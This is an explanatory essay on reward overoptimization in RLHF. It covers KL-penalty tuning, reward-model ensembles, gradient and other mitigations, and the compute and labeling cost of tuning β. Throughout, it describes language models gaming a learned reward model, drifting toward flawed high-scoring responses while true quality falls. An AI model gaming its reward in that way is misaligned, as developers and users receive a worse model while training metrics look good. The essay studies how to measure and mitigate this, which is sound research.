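# Is a reward overoptimization mitigation worth having if it only makes tuning easier?

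## Reward models, overoptimization and the KL coefficient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses people like. Developers first fine-tune the model on example responses that people wrote. They then ask people to compare responses to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to produce responses that score higher on the reward model.

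The reward model only estimates what people want, so a language model trained against it for long enough tends to drift toward bad responses that score well. As a simple safeguard, most RLHF systems penalize the language model for moving away from the model that training started from, and somebody has to choose the weight of that penalty. Researchers have proposed many other safeguards, but it is less clear how much they add once this weight is well chosen.

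### The proxy reward and the gold signal

Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is modeled as σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the comparisons. The formula uses only differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary.

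Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To test how well reward models generalize, they trained several on data from subsets of the contractors. These models predicted the preferences of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve on ordinary responses. They become less reliable when training pushes the language model toward responses unlike any that people compared.

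Training maximizes the proxy reward, which is the score from the learned reward model. The gold signal is the judgement used as the truth in an evaluation, such as human ratings. Overoptimization happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold signal falls.

Measuring this takes many gold judgements, and human ones are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This gold model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of the labels for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score during optimization.

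They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the language model's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them, and updates the weights to make the better-scoring ones more probable. A clip limits how much a single update can gain by shifting those probabilities.

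Both methods move the distribution of responses away from its starting point. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π, where π is the language model in training (called the policy) and π₀ is the starting model. For best-of-n the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 6 nats (units of natural logarithm).

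With d for the square root of the KL, and a and b for constants fitted to each set-up, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas describe the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the derivative of the second to zero puts its peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold score returns to its starting value at e times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The proxy reward climbs for most or all of this stretch, so a developer who watches only the training curve sees nothing wrong. Larger proxy models and more comparison data both improved gold scores. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the proxy failing on unfamiliar responses. For example, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past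 the point where it helps.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their set-up. Reward models resemble one another, so a gold model may share errors with its proxies that a human judge would not make.

### The penalized objective

The standard safeguard subtracts a multiple of the KL from the reward. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β is the KL coefficient. In typical code, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward-model score arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty β · (log π − log π₀) applies at each token.

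This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization of the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. The reward term can go inside the logarithm, which gives log(π / (π₀ · exp(r/β))). The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, so one divides it by its sum over all responses, Z(x). What remains is the KL between π and that normalized distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

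π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, it is the starting model with every response reweighted by exp(r/β).

To see what β does, suppose the starting model gives a certain nonsense response once in a million times, and a flaw in the reward model scores it 2 points above all the ordinary responses. At β = 1, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the nonsense by exp(2), about 7, so it remains very rare. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(20), about 485 million, and the optimal policy produces almost nothing else. The reward model's worst errors therefore dominate the policy when β is too small. If β is too large, say 100, the odds change by only 2%, and the policy stays almost the same as the starting model, even where the reward model was right.

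The solution depends only on the ratio r/β, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward model. The formula also assumes that optimization runs to completion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that PPO only approximately optimizes this objective. A real run stops short of the solution, so its result depends on its length as well as on β.

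### What happened when researchers varied the coefficient

The InstructGPT paper contains an early example of a sensitivity curve, a plot of the gold score against one hyperparameter (a setting that developers fix before training). Ouyang and colleagues trained models with different KL coefficients and had people rate the responses on a scale from 1 to 7. Results were poor both with no penalty (a coefficient of 0) and with a coefficient of 2, a hundred times the 0.02 used in the main training recipe. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, so a factor of two within that range seems to have mattered little.

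This result is from 2022 and concerns models built on GPT-3. The numbers are not useful as defaults for another reward model, but the shape, poor at both ends and good in between, is what we would expect from the solution above.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a penalized run has a better gold score than an unpenalized one at the same distance from the starting model. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several KL penalties and found no measurable improvement, as the curves of gold score against KL overlapped. A larger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the shared curve, which a developer can also reach by stopping an unpenalized run early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so they set the coefficient to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

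They warn twice in the paper that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and their experiments mostly used default PPO settings. Lambert states the opposite as a general rule, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. Unlike Lambert's textbook statement, the 2022 experiment is direct evidence, but a single experiment at one model size, with a result that could depend on hyperparameters, does not settle the matter.

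A KL coefficient of zero was harmful in the OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues but the default in the one by Gao and colleagues. Run length probably explains the difference. Ouyang and colleagues describe a recipe with a fixed 256,000 episodes (one prompt and one response each), and an unpenalized run of fixed length can easily go past its peak. Gao and colleagues recorded the whole run, so they could find the peak wherever it occurred.

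If the early-stopping account is right, tuning β selects a point on a fixed curve. A rival method can then beat a well-tuned penalty at the peak only by raising the curve itself. A method that only makes runs end nearer the peak may still be useful, but a developer with enough trial runs could get the same result by tuning β.

### Ensembles and other mitigations

A mitigation, as the word is used from here on, is any method meant to reduce overoptimization that goes beyond a plain KL penalty on a single reward model. The best-known family trains several reward models, typically on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and combines their scores. The hope is that the models agree where the data pins them down and scatter where they are guessing. There are three common rules:

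- The mean rule uses the average of the scores.
- The minimum rule uses the lowest score, so a response does well only if every model rates it highly.
- The variance-penalized rule uses the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores. It often goes by the name uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO).

If three models score a response at 2.0, 2.2 and −0.6, its mean is 1.2, its minimum is −0.6, and its variance-penalized score with λ = 0.5 is about 0.39. A second response that all three models score at 1.0 gets 1.0 under every rule, so only the mean ranks the first response above the second. None of the three rules helps against an error that all the models share. The variance penalty also adds another parameter to tune, λ.

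Other mitigations change the training updates instead of the reward model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize large gradients in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that a policy that exploits the reward model is often at a sharp maximum of the proxy reward.

### Where the KL penalty survives

The KL penalty is still the standard baseline for learned reward models. Lambert, in a book dated September 2026, calls it the most popular form of regularization and says most RLHF implementations use it.

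Researchers have dropped the KL term mainly in training with rule-based rewards, where a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes removing the term as common practice and says that doing so allows freer updates and led to neither overoptimization nor instability. That is plausible when the checker has few flaws to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues warn that removing the term risks reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward, when the score comes from a learned reward model or from a language model acting as judge.

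Practice does not always follow this division. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept a small KL coefficient of 0.001 on tasks with checkable answers and left the penalty out of its main results on the others. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which bases the reward on rubric grading, found that removing the penalty improved results after a certain amount of training. With the penalty on, performance on some grading guidelines got clearly worse as training went on.

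Some work with learned reward models also omits the KL penalty. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) propose a mitigation that adds a bonus to the reward, and they train without an explicit KL term.

### The dispute over what is left

That last paper shows why the baseline matters. Wang and colleagues report a peak gold score of 1.43 for their method, against 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The training loss had no explicit KL penalty, so the experiment lacks a tuned baseline, meaning a single reward model with a KL penalty whose coefficient was chosen by search. If a KL penalty only has the effect of early stopping, the omission hardly affects the comparison, because the peak scores already show each run stopped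 at its best point. But if the 2022 result depended on its hyperparameters, a tuned baseline might have closed the gap.

There is some evidence that mitigations can outperform a KL penalty even when its coefficient is varied. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a range of β values for a GRPO variant on a summarization task, using a 1-billion-parameter language model. Its method, SignCert-PO, reached a higher peak gold score than any of the penalized runs. The paper attributes this to SignCert-PO suppressing the updates for which the reward model is unreliable, whereas a KL penalty restrains movement equally in every direction. A method that did this well would raise the gold-score curve. Ackermann and colleagues also report better results than a KL penalty across several kinds of reward.

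In other cases the advantage disappears once the baseline has a good KL coefficient. The mitigation then adds reward models or hyperparameters without producing a better model. Its defenders can still argue that it reaches the same score with fewer trial runs, or that it loses less when the developer picks a poor β. A sceptic will reply that β is a single number, that trying five or six values of it may take less compute than training an ensemble, and that λ needs tuning as well.

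## What a robustness claim asserts, and what it is worth at equal peak

Suppose the sceptic is right that a single reward model with a well-chosen β reaches as high a peak as the mitigation. The defender can still claim that the mitigation is more robust. Researchers use "robust" for several different properties, and a method can have one without the others.

### Four meanings of "more robust"

A configuration is one choice of values for all of a method's hyperparameters, and a task is one combination of starting model, reward model and dataset. The peak score is the best gold score a method reaches over all the configurations tried. Hyperparameter robustness is how little the gold score falls when a configuration is not the best one for the task. A claim of robustness can then mean any of the following (a working classification, not one from the literature):

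1. The method has fewer hyperparameters to set.
2. Its gold score stays near the peak over a wider range of β.
3. One configuration works well across tasks.
4. The method loses less when β is far from its best value.

One of claims 2 and 4 can easily be true without the other, even though they sound alike. The table gives invented gold scores, as gains over the starting model, for three methods with the same peak.

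| β | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plateau method | −2.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Soft-landing method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The plateau method comes within 0.1 of the peak at four values of β, and the baseline at only one. At β = 0.001 the plateau method collapses as badly as the baseline. The soft-landing method is slightly worse than the baseline on either side of the peak, but it never loses more than 0.7. A developer who knows the right β to within a factor of three should prefer the plateau method, and one who has no idea of the right value should prefer the soft-landing method.

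SignCert-PO looks like a plateau method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that it beat the GRPO variant at β = 0.005 and 0.01, but that both methods collapsed at 0.001. The paper concludes that SignCert-PO widens the region in which training does not collapse but still needs a KL penalty.

A claim closer to the soft landing comes from work on direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and its loss includes β. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that its method, IS-DPO, kept the KL low and did not overoptimize even when β was small.

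A method can also work at a smaller β without being less sensitive to it, because its sensitivity curve may have shifted without widening. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, while its own method, χPO, works with a comparatively small one. That claim is about where the good values of β lie and doesn't establish how wide their range is.

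Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, report a similar contrast. Ensembles using the minimum or variance-penalized rule needed only β = 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2. But the single model's final gold score was also highest at 0.01. Better evidence of robustness is that both ensemble rules matched or beat the average single model at every β tested, with the largest margins at small β.

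In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) base their definition on claim 3. They call an algorithm insensitive if some fixed setting performs well across a set of environments. A wide range on each task does not guarantee this. If a method works for β between 0.003 and 0.1 on one task and between 0.3 and 10 on another, no single value works on both. A method with a narrower range needs no retuning if its best β is 0.03 on both tasks.

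The clearest measured example comes from optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) tested 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on nine training tasks and scored them by speed. Only 1% of DiLoCo's configurations failed, compared with 70% of NAdamW's. But NAdamW had the best single configuration for all nine tasks, which scored 0.989, while DiLoCo's best scored 0.786. DiLoCo is the better choice for someone who can try up to about five random configurations, and NAdamW is better for someone who can look up a good default.

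The same experiment shows how little claim 1 guarantees, since DiLoCo had four hyperparameters in the sweep and NAdamW had three. Failure rates also depend on the ranges that the researchers searched. The number of hyperparameters is partly a matter of definition. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) points out that Adam is really several optimizers, including an easy one with only the learning rate to tune and a harder, more powerful one with all four settings to tune.

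A designer can always remove a hyperparameter by fixing it or tying it to another. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) ties the weight λ on reward uncertainty to the KL penalty weight β by setting λ = 1/(2β). This gives λ = 5 at β = 0.1 and λ = 50 at β = 0.01. The developer now chooses only β, but a mistake in β changes both penalties. A β that is too low weakens the KL penalty and strengthens the uncertainty penalty, so the two changes might partly cancel, but only a sensitivity curve would show whether they do.

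### The expected loss near the peak

Claim 2 is the easiest to put a value on. The calculation below is a worked example with invented numbers, not a published result.

Let ε be ln(chosen β / best β), so ε is about 0.7 when β is twice its best value. A smooth curve is flat at its peak, so the loss near the peak is about ½·c·ε², where c measures how sharply the curve bends there. If the developer's errors have a root-mean-square size of σ, the expected loss is about ½·c·σ².

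Take c = 0.4 for the baseline and c = 0.1 for the mitigation:

| Typical error σ | β typically off by a factor of | Baseline loss | Mitigation loss | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The error shrinks by a factor of 5 and the advantage by a factor of 25, so the value of a flatter curve depends heavily on how badly the developer would otherwise choose β. If the gold scores are noise-free and the range includes the best value, a search over values spaced a factor of two apart leaves a typical error of about 0.2, and the mitigation can then improve the result very little.

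The table also assumes that developers are equally uncertain about both methods. They may know much more about how to set β for an ordinary KL penalty than about how to tune a new mitigation. If their typical tuning error is twice as large for the mitigation, its expected loss equals the baseline's.

There is good evidence for the quadratic shape, though not from RLHF. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 configurations in each of three settings: language-model pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and image classification. Near the best hyperparameters, the loss was close to a quadratic plus normally distributed noise. This held in a region covering a third to a half of the search space. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) builds on the same result. This evidence does not support the approximation outside that region, where a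 developer with σ = 1 will often be.

We can't infer anything about c from a tie at the peak. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared its algorithm with PPO and found similar final rewards. When the researchers varied the KL coefficient, the trade-off between reward and KL was also about the same for both. On that evidence, the newer algorithm has no robustness advantage over PPO, although the experiment used settings that earlier work had optimized for PPO.

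### What collapse at low β changes

Overshooting the peak of the gold score loses more of the gain than stopping short of it by the same factor, but the quadratic does not distinguish a β that is too low from one that is too high. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues gives the gold score as d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL. Under this formula, a run that ends at k times the peak's distance keeps a share k · (1 − log k) of the peak gain. A run that stops short by a factor of 2.7 keeps 74% of the gain, and a run that overshoots by the same factor keeps nothing.

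*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related algorithms with half the error of a quadratic in the KL, so the asymmetry is probably not specific to PPO.

To express this in terms of β, we need to know how far a run travels at each β. If the starting model's proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the exact solution of the penalized objective has a KL of s²/(2β²). Halving β then doubles d. This assumes that training runs to completion, and a shorter run would soften the effect. The resulting shares are again a worked example:

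| β compared with its best value | Share of peak gain kept | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One third | −30% | 40% |
| Half | 61% | 76% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 85% | 76% |
| Triple | 70% | 40% |

The quadratic overestimates the gain at a low β and underestimates it at a high one. In this model, c equals the peak gain, so the baseline's c = 0.4 means a peak gain of 0.4. A mitigation with the same peak and a curve twice as wide has c = 0.1, as before.

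If errors in log β follow a normal distribution, the baseline keeps on average exp(σ²/2) · (1 − σ²) of its peak gain. At σ = 0.2 this barely differs from the quadratic, and the mitigation's advantage is still 0.006. At σ = 1 the baseline's expected gain is zero, because occasional collapses cancel the gains from the successes, and the mitigation's advantage is 0.34 instead of the 0.15 given by the quadratic.

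However, a developer who knows that setting the value too low is the greater risk should aim above their best guess. In this model, the baseline does best when they multiply the guess by exp(σ²), which is 2.7 at σ = 1. The baseline then keeps 61% of the peak gain on average. The mitigation needs a smaller upward adjustment and keeps 88%, so its advantage is only 0.11. Asymmetry more than doubles the mitigation's value if the developer uses the unadjusted guess, but with these adjustments the mitigation is worth less than under the quadratic.

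A strong penalty can also lower accuracy. In an experiment on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty kept the policy to the starting model's mix of accepted answers, which was worse than the mix that training would have reached.

A low β does not always lead to collapse, either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tried five values from 0.1 down to 0.002 in an online form of DPO, and the smallest gave the highest gold rating. The best value may be even lower. Within that range, β could only be set too high, so protection against setting it too low would not have helped.

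### Whether the saving on tuning matters

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) argues that an algorithm that does well with little tuning is more useful than one that reaches its best performance only after a careful search. In the paper's illustration, optimizer E has a better but very narrow optimum, while optimizer F does well over most of its range, so F is likely to perform better on a small tuning budget. If their peaks were equal, the case for F would be stronger, because choosing it would not sacrifice peak performance.

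When a developer tunes a model once and people then use it many times, the tuning effort per use is small. Heavy use makes any gain in gold score more valuable, but it also justifies a more thorough search, which lowers σ and so removes the mitigation's advantage. A company with one widely used model should therefore expect little from a flatter curve, while a research group that trains dozens of models and uses each one briefly has more to gain. The benefit depends mostly on how many training runs can share one tuned β.

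Choosing β takes gold judgements as well as money. A developer with very few judgements will set β by habit, and their σ will stay large however much compute they have. This is perhaps the best argument for the mitigation, but it works only if the developer can set the mitigation's own hyperparameters without the gold signal. The SignCert-PO experiments do not test this, since the researchers chose every method's hyperparameters by the gold model's win rate.

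### Changing tasks and better defaults

A tuned β may also become wrong when the reward model changes. When Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model, they could keep the coefficient a fixed in their reinforcement learning formula while b changed smoothly. The best distance, exp(a/b − 1), therefore changes when a developer switches to a larger reward model. The amount of preference data can matter too. SignCert-PO had its largest advantage over the baseline with 116,000 comparisons, the smallest dataset in that test, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. Each new reward model can thus introduce a new error in β, which is an argument for claim 3.

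The sceptic can answer that the field just needs a better default for β. Teja S and colleagues treat the recommended range of settings as part of an optimizer. By that standard, the baseline should have a well-chosen default before anyone compares it with a mitigation.

The second-place entry in the optimizer benchmark was nominally a newer method called AdEMAMix, but Kasimbeg and colleagues found that it was in effect a well-tuned version of the older AdamW. The entry phased in AdEMAMix's new mechanism over 500,000 steps, but no task was expected to run for more than about 113,000. A version that did use the mechanism came twelfth out of thirteen.

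A default cannot remove all of the error, though. Suppose the default differs from the average best log β by m, and the best values vary from task to task with standard deviation s. The expected loss is then ½ · c · (m² + s²). A better default removes m, while a flatter curve reduces the loss from both terms. If the best β hardly moves between tasks, the default does nearly all the work at no cost. If it moves by a factor of three or more, no default will be good enough, and the mitigation has something to offer. (This is an inference from the quadratic model, not a measured result.)

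### The mitigation's own settings and costs

Most mitigations add hyperparameters of their own:

- Ensembles need a number of reward models, besides the λ of the variance-penalized rule.
- SignCert-PO needs a quantile that determines which responses it treats as unreliable.
- The gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues needs a strength, γ, and a step size for estimating the penalty.

An extra setting is harmless if almost any value works. Coste and colleagues found this for λ and concluded that it may not need tuning. They also found that four reward models generally did about as well as five. The minimum rule has no coefficient, but they warn that it can lower performance because it is so conservative.

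Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide a similar case in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, although their methods train on comparisons directly. They add a penalty to DPO that applies only once the probability of preferred responses has fallen by more than a budget δ. On a Llama model, the penalty moved the win rate from 73.1% to 74.4% on one benchmark and from 80.5% to 79.3% on another, roughly a tie. They also report much better stability across hyperparameters, but they searched two values of β for plain DPO and ten combinations of β and δ for the new version. The stability saves tuning only if a random pick from the ten does better than a random pick from the two.

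Mitigations differ in how much time and memory they add to training. In the SignCert-PO experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, a training step took 7.5 seconds with or without SignCert-PO. With AdvPO, another mitigation, it took 10.9 seconds, about 45% longer. An ensemble of three smaller reward models added no time, but an ensemble of full-sized ones would need more memory.

The slower mitigation adds 45% overhead to every training run, while trying five values of β instead of one takes four extra runs, once. After nine runs, the overhead exceeds the tuning saved, provided that the tuned β remains good for all nine. This limit doesn't apply to a method with negligible overhead. Either way, the overhead is only in training, and the finished model takes no extra compute to use.

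### Stability from changing little

A method can have a flat sensitivity curve because it barely changes the model. Teja S and colleagues illustrate this with an optimizer C that performs equally poorly at every setting. Chen and colleagues found a similar case with DPOP, a method that penalizes any fall in the probability of preferred responses. On one benchmark, a model trained with DPOP on one of their datasets won 48.9% of comparisons, compared with 47.6% for the untrained model and 58.1% for a model trained with plain DPO.

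Requiring an equal peak rules out optimizer C as long as the peak is a real improvement on the starting model, which it isn't always. On one dataset in the SignCert-PO experiments, the starting model had a win rate of 37.8%, the baseline fell to 26.9% after training, and a variance-penalized ensemble ended at 38.3%. The ensemble prevented a loss of about 11 points, but so would leaving the model untrained or setting β high enough to keep it close to where it started. Distinguishing useful robustness from a lack of change therefore requires comparing gains over the starting model at each configuration, not just the drop from each method's own peak.

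### Failures that nobody notices

So far the calculations have counted a collapse as a large loss of gold score. The harm can be greater if the developer doesn't notice the collapse and releases the model. Wang and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a flawed proxy but doesn't repair it. A mitigation that satisfies claim 4 is a second hedge, and one can value it like insurance.

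To use invented numbers, suppose a baseline run has a 5% chance of collapsing, a fifth of collapses go unnoticed, and releasing a collapsed model is as bad as losing 10 points of gold score. The expected harm is then 0.1 points, similar to the mitigation's advantage at σ = 1. If a few human ratings before release would catch 99% of collapses, the expected harm falls to 0.005 points, though the developer would have to repeat some runs. A developer who can run that check gets most of the protection without the mitigation.

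A developer who lacks the resources for it needs claim 4 in particular. A wider plateau helps if it moves the point of collapse beyond the values of β they are likely to choose. It may also give them false confidence, because a method that worked well at β = 0.005 and 0.01 can still collapse at 0.001, as SignCert-PO did.

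## The cost of tuning, and what a tuning budget buys

Trying another value of β requires another trial, in which the developer trains a policy, samples responses from it and collects gold judgements of those responses. A mitigation that needs fewer trials saves on all three, so its value depends on how much each trial costs and how many trials the baseline needs.

### Training and sampling

Ackermann and colleagues report running times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight GH200 GPUs. With a KL penalty, three runs took 30, 41 and 20 minutes to reach early stopping, an average of about four GPU-hours per run. A full trial takes longer, because nobody can tell which checkpoint is best until training has gone past it.

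Sampling from a trained policy takes little compute. Coste and colleagues report using about 700 A100 GPU-hours for one large evaluation, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and the proxy and gold reward models scored them. That is about 0.2 GPU-seconds per answer, so a few thousand answers take about a quarter of an hour on one GPU. The total was high because they ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. A developer can reuse the same answers for every smaller n, so tuning n requires no further sampling, whereas tuning β in PPO requires a new training run for each value.

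### How many labels a comparison takes

Suppose people compare each configuration's responses with a fixed set of reference responses, and the gold score is the share of comparisons the configuration wins. With n independent comparisons and a true win rate p, the measured win rate has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.25/n when p is near 0.5. If two such configurations have separate samples of n comparisons each, the difference between their measured win rates has variance of about 0.5/n and a standard error of about √(0.5/n).

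A test at 95% confidence detects a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives δ = 2.80 · √(0.5/n), or

n = 3.92 / δ²

| Difference in win rate | Labels per configuration | Labels for five configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 196,000 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 22,000 |
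| 5 points | 1,600 | 7,800 |
| 10 points | 390 | 2,000 |

Halving the difference between configurations quadruples the number of labels needed to tell them apart. Comparing five configurations that differ by 3 points takes about 22,000 human comparisons, half as many as the 43,008 Ackermann and colleagues used to train the reward model for their 3-billion-parameter policy. A developer who can pay for 22,000 more comparisons might do better to add them to the reward model's training data, since Gao and colleagues found that more data raises the gold score.

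Independent comparisons also need separate prompts, and these can run out. The validation split of AlpacaFarm, the dataset that Coste and colleagues used, has 2,000 prompts. With one label per prompt, this test can reliably detect only differences of about 4.4 points or more.

Comparing two configurations directly takes fewer comparisons than measuring each against the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a configuration that wins 53% of the time against the reference also wins 53% against one that ties with the reference. Detecting that takes about 2,200 comparisons in total, rather than 4,400 for each configuration. With five configurations there is no saving, because comparing all ten pairs takes 22,000 comparisons, the same as measuring all five against the reference. Picking a configuration without proving that it is better takes far fewer. With 390 comparisons per configuration,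 someone choosing between two whose win rates differ by 3 percentage points would pick the better one about 80% of the time.

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 and a human comparison costs $0.50 (both invented prices). The four GPU-hours of training in a trial then cost $12, and the 4,400 labels cost $2,200. Judging three checkpoints of each run instead of one would triple the labeling cost. Training gets more expensive as models grow, but the number of labels stays the same, so training is the main expense for a large enough model.

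A language model can also act as the judge. Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Labels then cost very little, but the judge may make errors that people would not.

### What the mitigations cost to run

An ensemble takes extra compute, once to train and again whenever it runs. Coste and colleagues normally trained five reward models instead of one, all on the same comparisons, so the ensemble needed no extra labels. They consider the extra training compute relatively small, because each model is a fine-tuned copy of a pretrained model.

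During policy training, all five reward models score every response. The ensemble is about a sixth of the size of the policy with the 44-million-parameter reward models in the paper's main experiments, but more than four times its size with the paper's 1.3-billion-parameter reward models. The same rule can therefore add very little compute or quite a lot, depending on the size of the reward model.

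The gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues requires a second forward and backward pass through the policy at each update, which raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1.2% longer. They measured this on mathematical problems with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and the percentage may differ in their RLHF runs, where responses had at most 106 tokens. The overhead is low partly because they reuse the sampled responses for the second pass. Sampling new ones would have almost doubled the running time.

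A mitigation can also shorten training. In the three timed comparisons, runs with the gradient penalty reached their stopping point after 22, 9 and 17 minutes, compared with 30, 41 and 20 for the KL penalty. Some of the difference may come from the learning rate, which Ackermann and colleagues tuned separately for each method, choosing 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the gradient penalty and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the KL penalty.

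A source of reward that needs less compute can also offset the overhead. In a test where a language model judged mathematical answers, training with the gradient penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes. Training without the penalty, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge, took 88 minutes and produced about as good a result.

Other mitigations need longer runs. Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model with the current policy every R steps. Larger values of R generally worked better, but they found that R = 400 took too much compute and mostly used 200. The choice of R therefore depends partly on the compute budget.

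### Counting the settings

| Method | Settings to choose | Cost paid once | Extra work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | β | None | One pass through the reference model |
| Ensemble, minimum rule | β, number of models | More reward models | Baseline's work, plus more scoring |
| Ensemble, variance-penalized | β, λ, number of models | More reward models | Baseline's work, plus more scoring |
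| Gradient penalty | γ, step size ε | None | A second forward and backward pass |

The minimum rule has no coefficient of its own, but the KL coefficient β still has to be tuned because Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty with PPO.

The gradient penalty has two settings but replaces β, so it adds one setting overall. Ackermann and colleagues kept ε at 0.001 in all their main experiments, but in RLHF they had to tune γ, just as they had to tune β. For their two smaller models, they list five values of β, from 0.03 to 0.15, and three values of γ, from 0.001 to 0.1. By that count, the gradient penalty saves two runs per search, which would offset its 1.2% overhead on about 165 later runs.

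The researchers probably tried more settings than their published lists show. The best γ they report for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is 0.03, which is not among the three listed values. They also tried three learning rates for each method on that model, and found by experiment that leaving the embedding and output layers out of the perturbation worked better. Later users can adopt such design choices without repeating the search if the choices also suit their own task.

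### The tuning curve

A tuning curve plots the expected best score against the number of configurations tried. It shows how many trials a method needs, which we can't work out from the number of settings. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate the curve from a single random search, without further training.

Suppose a researcher has drawn B configurations at random and measured their scores, sorted from lowest to highest as x₁, …, x_B. The estimate treats these scores as the full set of possible outcomes. One new draw then scores at most xᵢ with probability i/B. All of n independent draws score at most xᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ. The best of them is exactly xᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ, so the expected best score is

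E(n) = Σᵢ xᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

At n = 1 this is the average score of all the configurations. As n grows, the curve rises toward the best score observed.

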